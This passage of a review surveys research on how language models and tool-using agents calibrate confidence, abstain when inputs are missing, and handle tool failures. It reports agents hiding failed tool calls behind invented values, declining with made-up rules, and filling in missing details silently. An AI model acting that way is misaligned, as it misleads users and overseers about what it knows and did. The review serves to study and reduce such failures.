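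In the pizza problem, a model might reasonably give the answer "3" a confidence of 0.7, because 12 is the smallest number of slices that divides into both thirds and quarters, but the inputs are still insufficient. The inputs are also insufficient in the Super Bowl case, although the answer is almost certainly right, as it was for the 54 questions that van Buuren's model had memorised.

In most real decisions, no inputs settle the answer. In the earlier example, 2% of payments with all five fields and a matching device are fraudulent. The approval is completely stable, but the inputs don't prove that the payment is legitimate. An agent making such decisions needs a threshold for how much certainty is enough.

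### Clues that arrive one at a time

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested whether a model's confidence rises in step with the information it receives. In one guessing game, the model had to name a city from clues, such as that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. In another, it had to name an object from the answers to yes-or-no questions. The models guessed after every clue.

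One model wrote clues about a secret answer while another guessed the answer and judged whether any others still fitted. A conversation ended when the guess was right and the second model judged that no other answer fitted. The researchers discarded conversations that never met both conditions, then showed the rest to four open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

One proposal is that confidence should match accuracy at each level of information and rise as useful clues arrive. The second requirement is reasonable on average but too strict for single conversations. For example, if the clues so far point to Jakarta and the next one is that the city is inland, a good model should drop Jakarta and may be less sure of its next guess.

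Conversations vary in length, so the researchers measure the level of information by the share of the conversation completed. The third clue of six and the fifth of ten are both at level 0.5. They sort the guesses into bins by level and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where B is the number of bins. If confidence is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in three bins and accuracy is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the InfoECE is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.27.

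Unlike ordinary ECE, InfoECE doesn't separate high scores from low ones within a bin, so errors can cancel. A model that gave every guess a score equal to the average accuracy at that guess's level would have an InfoECE of zero.

For the second requirement, they use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation. It subtracts the share of pairs in which confidence falls from the share in which it rises. For confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, confidence rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

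Zhang, Yang and colleagues also propose a new confidence signal. They show the model its guess and ask whether the information so far is enough to make that guess the only correct answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". The table compares this signal's InfoECE with that of three others, including the probability the model assigns to its guess being true.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-70B, cities | Llama-3.1-70B, objects | Qwen2.5-72B, cities | Qwen2.5-72B, objects |
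|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.670 | 0.479 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.569 | 0.330 | 0.689 | 0.457 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.576 | 0.421 |
| Probability of "sufficient" | 0.053 | 0.131 | 0.283 | 0.459 |

Asking whether the information was sufficient worked very well for Llama, but for Qwen it helped only with cities. The city game suits this question because there are so many cities that a guess is seldom right until the clues are sufficient, so sufficiency and accuracy rise together. For a yes-or-no question with no evidence, however, the probability of sufficiency should be 0, while the right confidence is 0.5.

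### Real clues and filler

Confidence might rise just because a conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced a real clue with filler, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." In the city game, Llama-3.1-70B's sufficiency score rose from 0.14 to 0.28 after a real clue but fell to 0.03 after filler.

Filler adds no information, so the score should have stayed at 0.14, but the paper treats the fall as evidence that the score tracks information. Qwen2.5-72B did worse. Its sufficiency score fell from 0.65 to 0.53 after filler and to 0.52 after a real clue.

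Across all models and signals in the two games, filler caused a statistically significant change in 18 of 40 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about two. Real clues did so in 27.

The sufficiency score also depended on the format of the clues. When the researchers put the clues for the object game into a single summary, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 0.35 to 0.15, though its accuracy hardly changed. A developer who uses this score should therefore fit it to past outcomes from inputs in the same format the agent will see.

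### Calibration at each turn

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the user argues back. Its measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE for all answers given at turn T. ECE@T groups answers by confidence, so it avoids the cancelling between overconfidence and underconfidence that InfoECE allows within a level.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions and then received a message trying to persuade it to change its answer. The expected calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 at the second, because the model became overconfident. Across three sets of questions, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose.

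Their remedy, MTCal, trains a probe on the model's internal states to predict, for each answer, the accuracy of answers with similar confidence at the same turn. On the trivia questions, the second-turn ECE fell to 0.023. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200, so the probe probably improved the general level of confidence more than the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

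### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A separate model can also judge whether the context is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer, whether or not that answer is true. The model therefore doesn't need to know the right answer, but it can judge a false passage to be sufficient.

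In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because this could be Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. This is a strict standard, since most people would be confident from the first statement alone that Ali lives in France.

Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human judgements of whether the context was sufficient to answer a question in 93% of 115 cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three datasets. The models they tested correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. The models had learned some of these answers in training, while other questions had only two possible answers or needed one learned fact to complete the evidence. An agent that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would give none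 of these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression to the sufficiency rating and the model's own confidence, and abstain when the resulting score is below a chosen threshold. The fitted correction for payments similarly used both the score and whether the device check was missing. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, accuracy on the questions it answered rose by over 10% at the strictest thresholds. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose by over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on the harder Musique questions, the fitted formula gave the sufficiency rating no weight.

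These gains come from choosing better which questions to answer, and they don't prove that the combined score is calibrated. The rater in this experiment was a smaller model that read the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and rated the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. It can miss cases where the necessary facts are split across pieces, so a better rater might increase the gains.

### Reasoning models and abstention

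*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. Others have false premises or no known answer. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A model counts as abstaining if it asks for the missing fact or explains why no definite answer is possible.

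Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this average covers only two pairs of models. It argues that rewarding only correct final answers in training favours giving a definite answer over admitting failure.

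In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining, though only four of the six families accounted for the second result.

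Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Gu and colleagues measured this on questions with missing information. Qwen3-30B identified the missing information in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified it in 45.3% and abstained in 18.6%. Much of the failure to abstain therefore occurs after a model's reasoning has identified what is missing.

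### Finding the missing fact

An agent that notices a gap still has to ask for the information that would fill it. Li, Kim and Wang removed one needed value from each of many problems and asked models to choose the question that would make the problem solvable. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly for 91% of school maths problems, but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. A simple program that searched up to ten steps ahead found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems.

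A model that can solve the complete problem may still fail to choose the right question when a value is missing. On the logic problems that GPT-4o could solve with the value restored, it chose the right question only 27% of the time, the same as on the full set.

Some of the planning problems don't give the position of a block, but their shortest solution is the same wherever the block is. The correct choice for these problems is that no question is needed, so an agent that asked about every missing detail would get them wrong.

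The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones would probably do much better on such small problems. The test is easier than real work in that a single answer always provides the missing information and the right question is on the list.

### Training models to stop

Judge-Then-Solve, a method from Gu and colleagues, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. If the model judges the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and say what is missing.

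| Model and method | Abstained when information was missing | Right when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt to check first | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, prompt to check first | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |

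Prompting Qwen to check for missing information achieved most of the gain without training. After training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed missing information, but Qwen still failed to notice it in 27% of cases.

The method's value depends on how often information is missing. If 50 of 1,000 questions lacked a needed fact, the trained DeepSeek model would avoid about 35 unsupported answers but give about 48 fewer correct answers to the other 950. Gu and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile in fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

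The training reward also has a side effect. Abstaining earns 1 point if information is missing and loses 1 if it isn't. A right answer to a complete question earns 1, and any other answer earns nothing. If s is the probability that information is missing and p is the chance of answering correctly if it isn't, then

- abstaining earns s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average, and
- answering earns (1 − s)p.

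If a model is sure it can solve the complete version of a question, it should abstain only when the probability that facts are missing is above 2/3. When a question is complete but far too hard for the model, that probability is 0, so abstaining loses a point and guessing loses nothing. The reward therefore trains a model to detect missing facts, but also to guess when it has all the facts and doesn't know the answer.

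Tsvilodub and colleagues compared models with 83 people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they needed at most about the first quarter of it to identify what was missing. The researchers then rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed that information was missing.

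Their reward for a response is

0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the first sentence that identifies the missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6, it earns about 0.92.

On four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a simple length penalty. Rewarding only correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention, and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The efficiency term's clearest benefit is therefore shorter reasoning.

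### Answering a different question

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that fails to abstain has answered a different question than the user asked. For example, if a problem doesn't say how many slices Jenny's pizza had and the model assumes 12, it has solved a problem about a 12-slice pizza.

Their method, Trace Inversion, has three steps:

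1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
3. Three separate checks compare the two questions, and the agent abstains if at least two of them find a mismatch.

The researchers tested four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as correct if the model abstained where its answer would have been wrong or answered where it would have been right. Trace Inversion beat five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. When gpt-oss-120b used Trace Inversion, its decisions were correct 76% of the time, compared with 61% when it used a threshold on token probabilities.

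The idea fits van Buuren's example of the model that interpreted AFC as the Asian Football Confederation. It is less convincing when a model interprets the question correctly but gets a date wrong, because the reconstructed question would then match the original. The method also produces a yes-or-no decision, so converting that into a confidence score requires a record of past outcomes.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, separate two reasons for abstaining. When asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, several leading models of 2025 answered "Quasimodo", although the user might have meant the real cathedral. Their method prompts the model to consider the question from several angles, such as history and literature. If the answers disagree, the method reports a conflict, and if they mostly amount to "I don't know", it reports a lack of knowledge.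 The distinction is useful because an agent may need to ask the user about a conflict, whereas it needs to search when it lacks knowledge.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models show that the problem persists, but reasoning doesn't always make it worse. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, larger versions of GPT-5.4 were hardly better at abstaining, and more reasoning made abstention rarer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models that can answer with or without extended reasoning. When the models had search results, turning reasoning on raised the rate of correct abstention by an average of 11.6 percentage points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven.

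The kind of gap also matters, since a model can detect an empty search result more easily than a missing detail in the user's question. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an "I don't know" response in 79.4% of cases where no evidence was available. Qwen2.5-32B did so in only 23.7%, although the two performed about equally well on answerable questions. Claude scored 0.34 on questions that left out a detail, compared with 0.78 on answerable questions.

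*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models guessing when information was missing and asking for information they didn't need. Gemini 3 Flash filled in a missing value with "2020" and didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 asked for a customer's account number when the order number was enough.

The models tested here are all less capable than the best models of late 2026. But hallucination rates still varied widely among the leading models that autumn, which suggests that greater ability alone doesn't make a model abstain.

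### Why abstention and calibration need separate tests

Suppose two agents each face 100 questions with sufficient information and 100 without. The second 100 have four equally likely answers.

| Agent | Sufficient information | Insufficient information | Correct abstentions | Calibration gap on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers all with confidence 0.99, 80 right | Abstains on all | 100% | 0.19 |
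| B | Answers all with confidence 0.80, 80 right | Answers all with confidence 0.25, 25 right | 0% | 0 |

Agent A would get full marks for abstention on a test like AbstentionBench, but it is badly overconfident when it answers. Agent B is calibrated in both groups but never abstains. B's problem is easier to fix, because a rule to abstain below a confidence of 0.5 would make it abstain on exactly the same questions as A. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake or delay would do and how much work a review would take, so a well-calibrated agent may sensibly answer some questions for which a benchmark rewards abstaining. If a wrong guess about the pizza does little harm, an agent with a confidence of 0.7 might as well answer "3" and state its assumption.

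However, B's confidence of 0.25 doesn't show why it is low. If the agent has all the facts but finds the question hard, it should use a stronger model or hand the question to a person, because asking the user for more information won't help. If a fact is missing, the agent should ask for it, because a stronger model may do no better than guess.

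## Confidence for agents that act over many steps

When an agent takes many steps, information missing at one step may no longer appear to be missing at the next. Suppose the device check returns last week's result in a response marked as successful. The payment agent writes "device matches" in its notes, and at a later step it reads that note along with the other four fields. All five inputs now seem present, so the agent reports a confidence of 0.98, although nothing has checked the device in use today.

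A timeout has the same effect if the agent invents a result. An assumed parameter is harder to catch because the tool's answer is genuine. If a customer with two accounts disputes "the March payment" and the agent guesses which account they mean, the lookup returns accurate data that may be about the wrong payment and doesn't show that the agent guessed.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model hides a gap in this way. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or declined to answer by citing a rule or limit that didn't exist.

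| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Timeout or server error | 0% |
| Redacted value, marked as successful | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, marked as successful | 23.3% |
| Stale or expired value, marked as successful | 18.6% |
| Response without the needed field, marked as successful | 14.0% |
| Empty result, marked as successful | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value, marked as successful | 3.5% |

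The model reported every failure that the tool flagged. It gave dishonest answers only when it had to infer the failure, and some of those answers just repeated the unusable value. Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered. This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% overall. An agent could store that statement next to the value, so that later steps would still have a record of the failure. However, every call in these tests failed, so the results don't show how often a model would report a failure when the tool had worked.

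*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that later steps can recover when an agent honestly reports a failure, but not when it silently invents a result. In its experiments, a second model that checked the agent against the tools' recorded outputs reduced invented answers. This makes sense because the recorded output still shows that the value is missing, even when the agent's notes don't.

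### Calibration of a step and of a trajectory

A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and the results it gets back. At each step, an agent can report its confidence in the current action (step confidence) and its confidence that the whole task will succeed (trajectory confidence). Step confidence is calibrated if 80% of the steps scored 0.8 achieve their own goal. Trajectory confidence is calibrated if 80% of the trajectories scored 0.8 at a given step end in success. Lin and colleagues require trajectory confidence to be calibrated at each step separately, counting only the trajectories that reach that step.

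Multiplying the step scores can give the wrong score for a trajectory when the outcomes of the steps depend on each other. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must succeed at two steps, where one toss of a fair coin decides the outcome of both.

| | Both steps succeed on heads | Step 1 succeeds on heads, step 2 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Step 2 succeeds | 50% | 50% |
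| Product of the step scores | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Task succeeds | 50% | 0% |

A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step in both cases, but the product is wrong in both. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the coin this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

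A missing or stale input can make several steps fail together. Suppose three steps all use one customer record, which is out of date 10% of the time, and they fail only when it is. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and multiplying the three success rates gives about 0.73. But all three steps succeed whenever the record is current, which is 90% of the time. The correct calculation multiplies each step's probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, which here is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9.

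Lin and colleagues found that the outcomes of different steps were linked in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. Qwen3.5-9B made no wrong step in its first 20 in 62% of trajectories, although multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives only 49%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

Overconfidence in the individual steps can matter more than these links between errors. Suppose an agent takes four unrelated steps, states a confidence of 0.95 in each and is right 78% of the time. The product of its scores is 0.81, but all four steps succeed only 37% of the time, so the gap grows from 0.17 for each step to 0.44 for all four. When Lin and colleagues multiplied a model's confidence over chains of four quiz questions, the ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for the chains.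 Errors appeared to be linked in only one of the four conditions, and the evidence for that was marginal. The estimated effect of the link in that condition was about a tenth of the effect of the overconfidence.

Multiplying the step confidences is also valid only if one failed step ruins the whole task. An agent that retries a timed-out device check can still reach the right decision, so its trajectory score has to allow for recovery.

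### Late overconfidence

Lin and colleagues tested trajectory confidence directly by asking agents at every step how likely the task was to succeed, then comparing each answer with the eventual outcome. Their trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) is the ordinary ECE of all these answers pooled. It needs only the final outcome of each trajectory, which is much easier to obtain than a judgement of every step.

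Pooling answers from different steps can hide large calibration errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and always states a confidence of 0.6. Sixty attempts finish before step 5, and 56 of these succeed. The other 40 reach step 5, and 14 of these succeed. The agent is underconfident at step 1, when 70% of its attempts will succeed, and overconfident at step 5, when only 35% of the remaining attempts will. Pooled over the two steps, 84 of its 140 answers (60%) come from successful attempts, so the TC-ECE is zero.

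Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real agents. The table shows average confidence minus the success rate, early and late in the trajectory. It also compares the AUROC of stated confidence with that of a baseline that uses only the step number. The agents had up to 6 steps for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, and up to 50 for ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
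|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts the outcome well in ALFWorld because successful attempts tend to finish early, while failing ones run towards the step limit. It scored better than both models' stated confidence on TC-ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence tended to be higher in failed trajectories than in successful ones, so relying on it would be worse than ignoring it. On HotpotQA, the differences between Qwen's confidence and the baseline were too uncertain to show which was better.

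Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, gave a different result. It answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, against 66% for Qwen, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice Qwen's. Its confidence did rank trajectories better than the step number, which had an AUROC of only 0.495 because most trajectories were short and similar in length. Gemini's gap grew from 0.245 early on to 0.608 late, although the late figure rests on only 13 answers. Developers therefore need to check for each agent whether stated confidence is more informative than the step number.

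A correction based on stated confidence alone cut Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed its overconfidence at late steps. Adding the step number to the correction should help, just as accounting for the missing device check improved the payment correction.

In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident on average about their next action, even late in the trajectory, when they were badly overconfident about the whole task. A developer who tests only one of these scores would learn little about the other.

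Even so, the models' confidence in single actions was little help in predicting their first mistake. Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong move about a third of the way through a trajectory and Llama about a fifth of the way, and both gave that move a confidence of about 0.85. They returned to the state before the mistake in about 60% of these trajectories, but completed the task in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama). Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps spent undoing the mistake. Another possible reason is that mistakes are more common on tasks the model would have failed anyway because they are too hard for it.

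### Search tools and code tools

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: without tools, prompted to use a tool, and trained to use it. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
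|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model surer of its wrong answers, and running code made it less sure. Xuan and colleagues say this is because code often produces an error message when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't contain the answer. This fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that models handle explicit failures far better than silent ones.

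The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The model used search for factual questions and code for maths, so the type of question could explain part of the difference between the two tools. Confidence on wrong answers also doesn't measure calibration. When Xuan and colleagues prompted the model to use code on MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points but its confidence on wrong answers fell by only 6, so its overall overconfidence may have grown. Even after training with code, its confidence on wrong answers was close to 0.9.

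Their remedy is to include confidence in the training reward. They first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, correctness minus the Brier score. The ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The reward helps explain the drop in accuracy, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01, barely more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

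Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the reward for an answer given with confidence q to

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if it is right, and
- −β₂q² if it is wrong.

A right answer now always scores at least 1, and a wrong one never scores more than 0. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.11 on average, so it is worth attempting. Stating the true probability gives the highest average score only if the two weights are equal.

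With this reward, the small model had an accuracy of 45.5% and an ECE of 0.303 on Natural Questions. The three models tested had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their ECE was still between 0.24 and 0.33 on the two sets of search questions they had trained on. The improvement carried over to a commercial search service. But Xuan and colleagues used ordinary search results, so the tests don't show whether the trained models lower their confidence when a search misses the document they need.

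### Features of the whole trajectory

A developer can train a separate model to estimate the chance of success from a record of the trajectory, instead of asking the agent for a score. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features from the probability of every token the agent wrote. The features include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the start and end, and the number of steps. A logistic regression, trained on past trajectories with known outcomes, converts the features into a score. One version drops the features that don't help.

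They tested the method on eight benchmarks, with agents that call tools by writing Python code. The table shows three of them: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HLE (very difficult exam questions).

| Score | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, GPQA | ECE, HLE | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, GPQA | AUROC, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
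| Token probabilities in the last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
| Features of the whole trajectory | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The GPQA result is the most convincing, since both calibration and ranking improved. The large drop in ECE on HLE is less impressive than it looks. The ECE and Brier scores of the uncorrected methods suggest that the agents got only about 10% of these questions right. If so, a method that gave every trajectory a score of 0.10 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, the same Brier score as the new method.

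The method has no direct information about missing inputs. A timeout may show up indirectly if the agent hesitates or takes extra steps, but a stale record that the agent accepts may not affect its token probabilities. Developers could add a feature for each tool's status, which would let the regression learn how much each known failure matters. They would still need access to token probabilities.

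Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared simpler scores on four sets of tool-using tasks and five models. They scored confidence by repeating each task three times and measuring how far the trajectories agreed, by asking the model to judge its own trajectory, or by combining its token probabilities. Agreement was often the best predictor of success, and self-judgement was usually the best of the methods that needed less computation. Results for token probabilities depended heavily on how they combined the steps.

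One of Bouchard and Chauhan's measures of agreement compares which types of action two trajectories contain. If the first looks up the customer, checks the device and approves the payment, and the second skips the device check, they share two of three types, so agreement is 2/3. If both take all three actions, agreement is 1, even if both device checks return the same stale result. Bouchard and Chauhan state that they don't measure the uncertainty in what tools return. Repeating a task to compare trajectories is also impractical when its actions have real effects, such as sending money.

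### Keeping doubts in memory

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use confidence to change what the agent does next. The method needs no training and works as follows:

1. With each action, the agent states its confidence and explains any doubts. It keeps both in its memory for later steps.
2. If confidence is below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders the step three times, with instructions to address those doubts.
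3. For each proposed action, the agent adds up the confidence of the attempts that chose it and divides by three. It provisionally picks the action with the highest result.
4. If that result is still below the threshold, the agent loads its full history and tries again.

Suppose two attempts propose waiting for the device check, with confidence 0.8 and 0.7, and one proposes approving the payment, with confidence 0.95. Waiting scores 0.5 and approving about 0.32, so waiting wins. These scores aren't probabilities of being right. With a threshold of 0.9, all three attempts would have to agree, with an average confidence of at least 0.9, to avoid the fourth step.

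The success rate rose from 63.6% to 74.3% in ALFWorld and from 29.3% to about 43% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. On a test of long research reports, the best version scored 52.1, against 50.6 for the best competing system. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also scored each whole trajectory by its lowest confidence. This score is right if the steps are calibrated and always fail together, as with the three steps that used one record, but too high if they fail independently. The score's ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.093 in ALFWorld and from 0.329 to 0.210 in WebShop.

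This approach suits missing inputs well because an agent can record "approved without a device check" as its doubt and keep that note until the end. When memory is limited, the note can outlast the original tool result. But the approach helps only with gaps the agent noticed, and these tests didn't deliberately make tools fail. Reconsidering also often raised confidence more in failed trajectories than in successful ones, so higher confidence afterwards doesn't show that the agent has resolved the doubt.

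### Confidence before a tool call

An agent can catch some assumed parameters before it calls a tool. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a tool call is right from the model's internal states. They read out the draft call each layer would have produced and measure its similarity to the final call. The idea is that a call is more trustworthy if it took shape gradually than if it changed sharply in the last few layers. A classifier trained on 1,500 calls labelled right or wrong combines these similarities with the probability of the call's tokens.

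They tested three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on requests that involved 50 tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best version lowered a smoothed form of ECE from 0.229 to 0.032, but rescaling the token probabilities did just as well. The extra information from the layers was more useful for choosing which calls to make. With a reward of 1 for a right call and a penalty of 9 for a wrong one, an agent should make a call only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Overall, the method earned more reward under such rules than the rescaled probabilities did.

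The classifier scores the call before the tool runs, so the score can't reflect a timeout or a stale result. It might give a lower score to a call with a guessed account number, but the test marks each call only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether calls with guessed values get lower scores.

According to *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), SAGE-Agent (Suri and colleagues, 2026) models the uncertainty in a tool's parameters, picks informative questions for the user and penalises redundant ones. Suppose a customer asks for a refund without saying which of two accounts to use, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the first. If a refund to the wrong account costs $200, choosing the first has an expected loss of $60, so a question that takes up customer time worth a few dollars is worthwhile. Asking for the date of the payment would be redundant if the agent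 could look it up.

This method represents missing inputs more explicitly than the others here, because it treats each parameter the user left out as something to ask about. But it covers only a tool's listed parameters, not the result the tool returns.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained a small model to help an agent decide when to ask the user. To collect training data, they copied the environment at 1,036 points in simulated tasks and tested each available option: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The model learned to predict each option's chance of success, cost and risk of an unauthorised change. Using these predictions to guide the agent raised the overall score by up to 0.0575, and beat a decision rule adapted from Suri and colleagues' SAGE-Agent by about 0.15. If both figures refer to the same agent and tasks, the agent did worse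 with the adapted rule than with no guidance, but the comparison didn't include the complete SAGE-Agent system.

### Tools made to fail on purpose

A limited search found no studies that make tools fail on purpose and also record the agent's confidence. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) lists four earlier studies that inject failures and mainly measure whether agents detect a fault, recover from it or complete the task. Sethi and colleagues also injected failures, but recorded honesty. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) comes closest to the case of an assumed parameter, because it inserts a wrong argument that looks valid and compares the result with a clean run of the same task.

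Kraishan's experiment gives some idea of how much an agent's reaction to a tool result could contribute to a confidence score. It tested six models, including two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, on many multi-step tasks, with a single failure introduced into each. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Reasoning models noticed failures less often than ordinary versions from the same families, and telling agents to check each result didn't help.

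Suppose 5% of an agent's tool results are plausible but wrong. At these rates, a result that the agent accepts has a probability of being wrong of

(0.05 × 0.412) / (0.05 × 0.412 + 0.95 × 0.732) ≈ 0.03,

and one that it questions has a probability of about 0.10. The agent's reaction therefore contains some information, but accepting a result removes less than half of the original risk. The true value of the reaction may be somewhat higher, because some of the problems reported in trials without an injected fault were genuine errors from the simulated tools.

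## How to test confidence on incomplete inputs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gives each one a confidence of 0.8. In 800 of them the inputs are complete, and 720 of those decisions (90%) are right. In the other 200 some inputs are missing, and only 80 (40%) are right. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 decisions are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the agent's confidence is 0.1 too low when the inputs are complete and 0.4 too high when they aren't.

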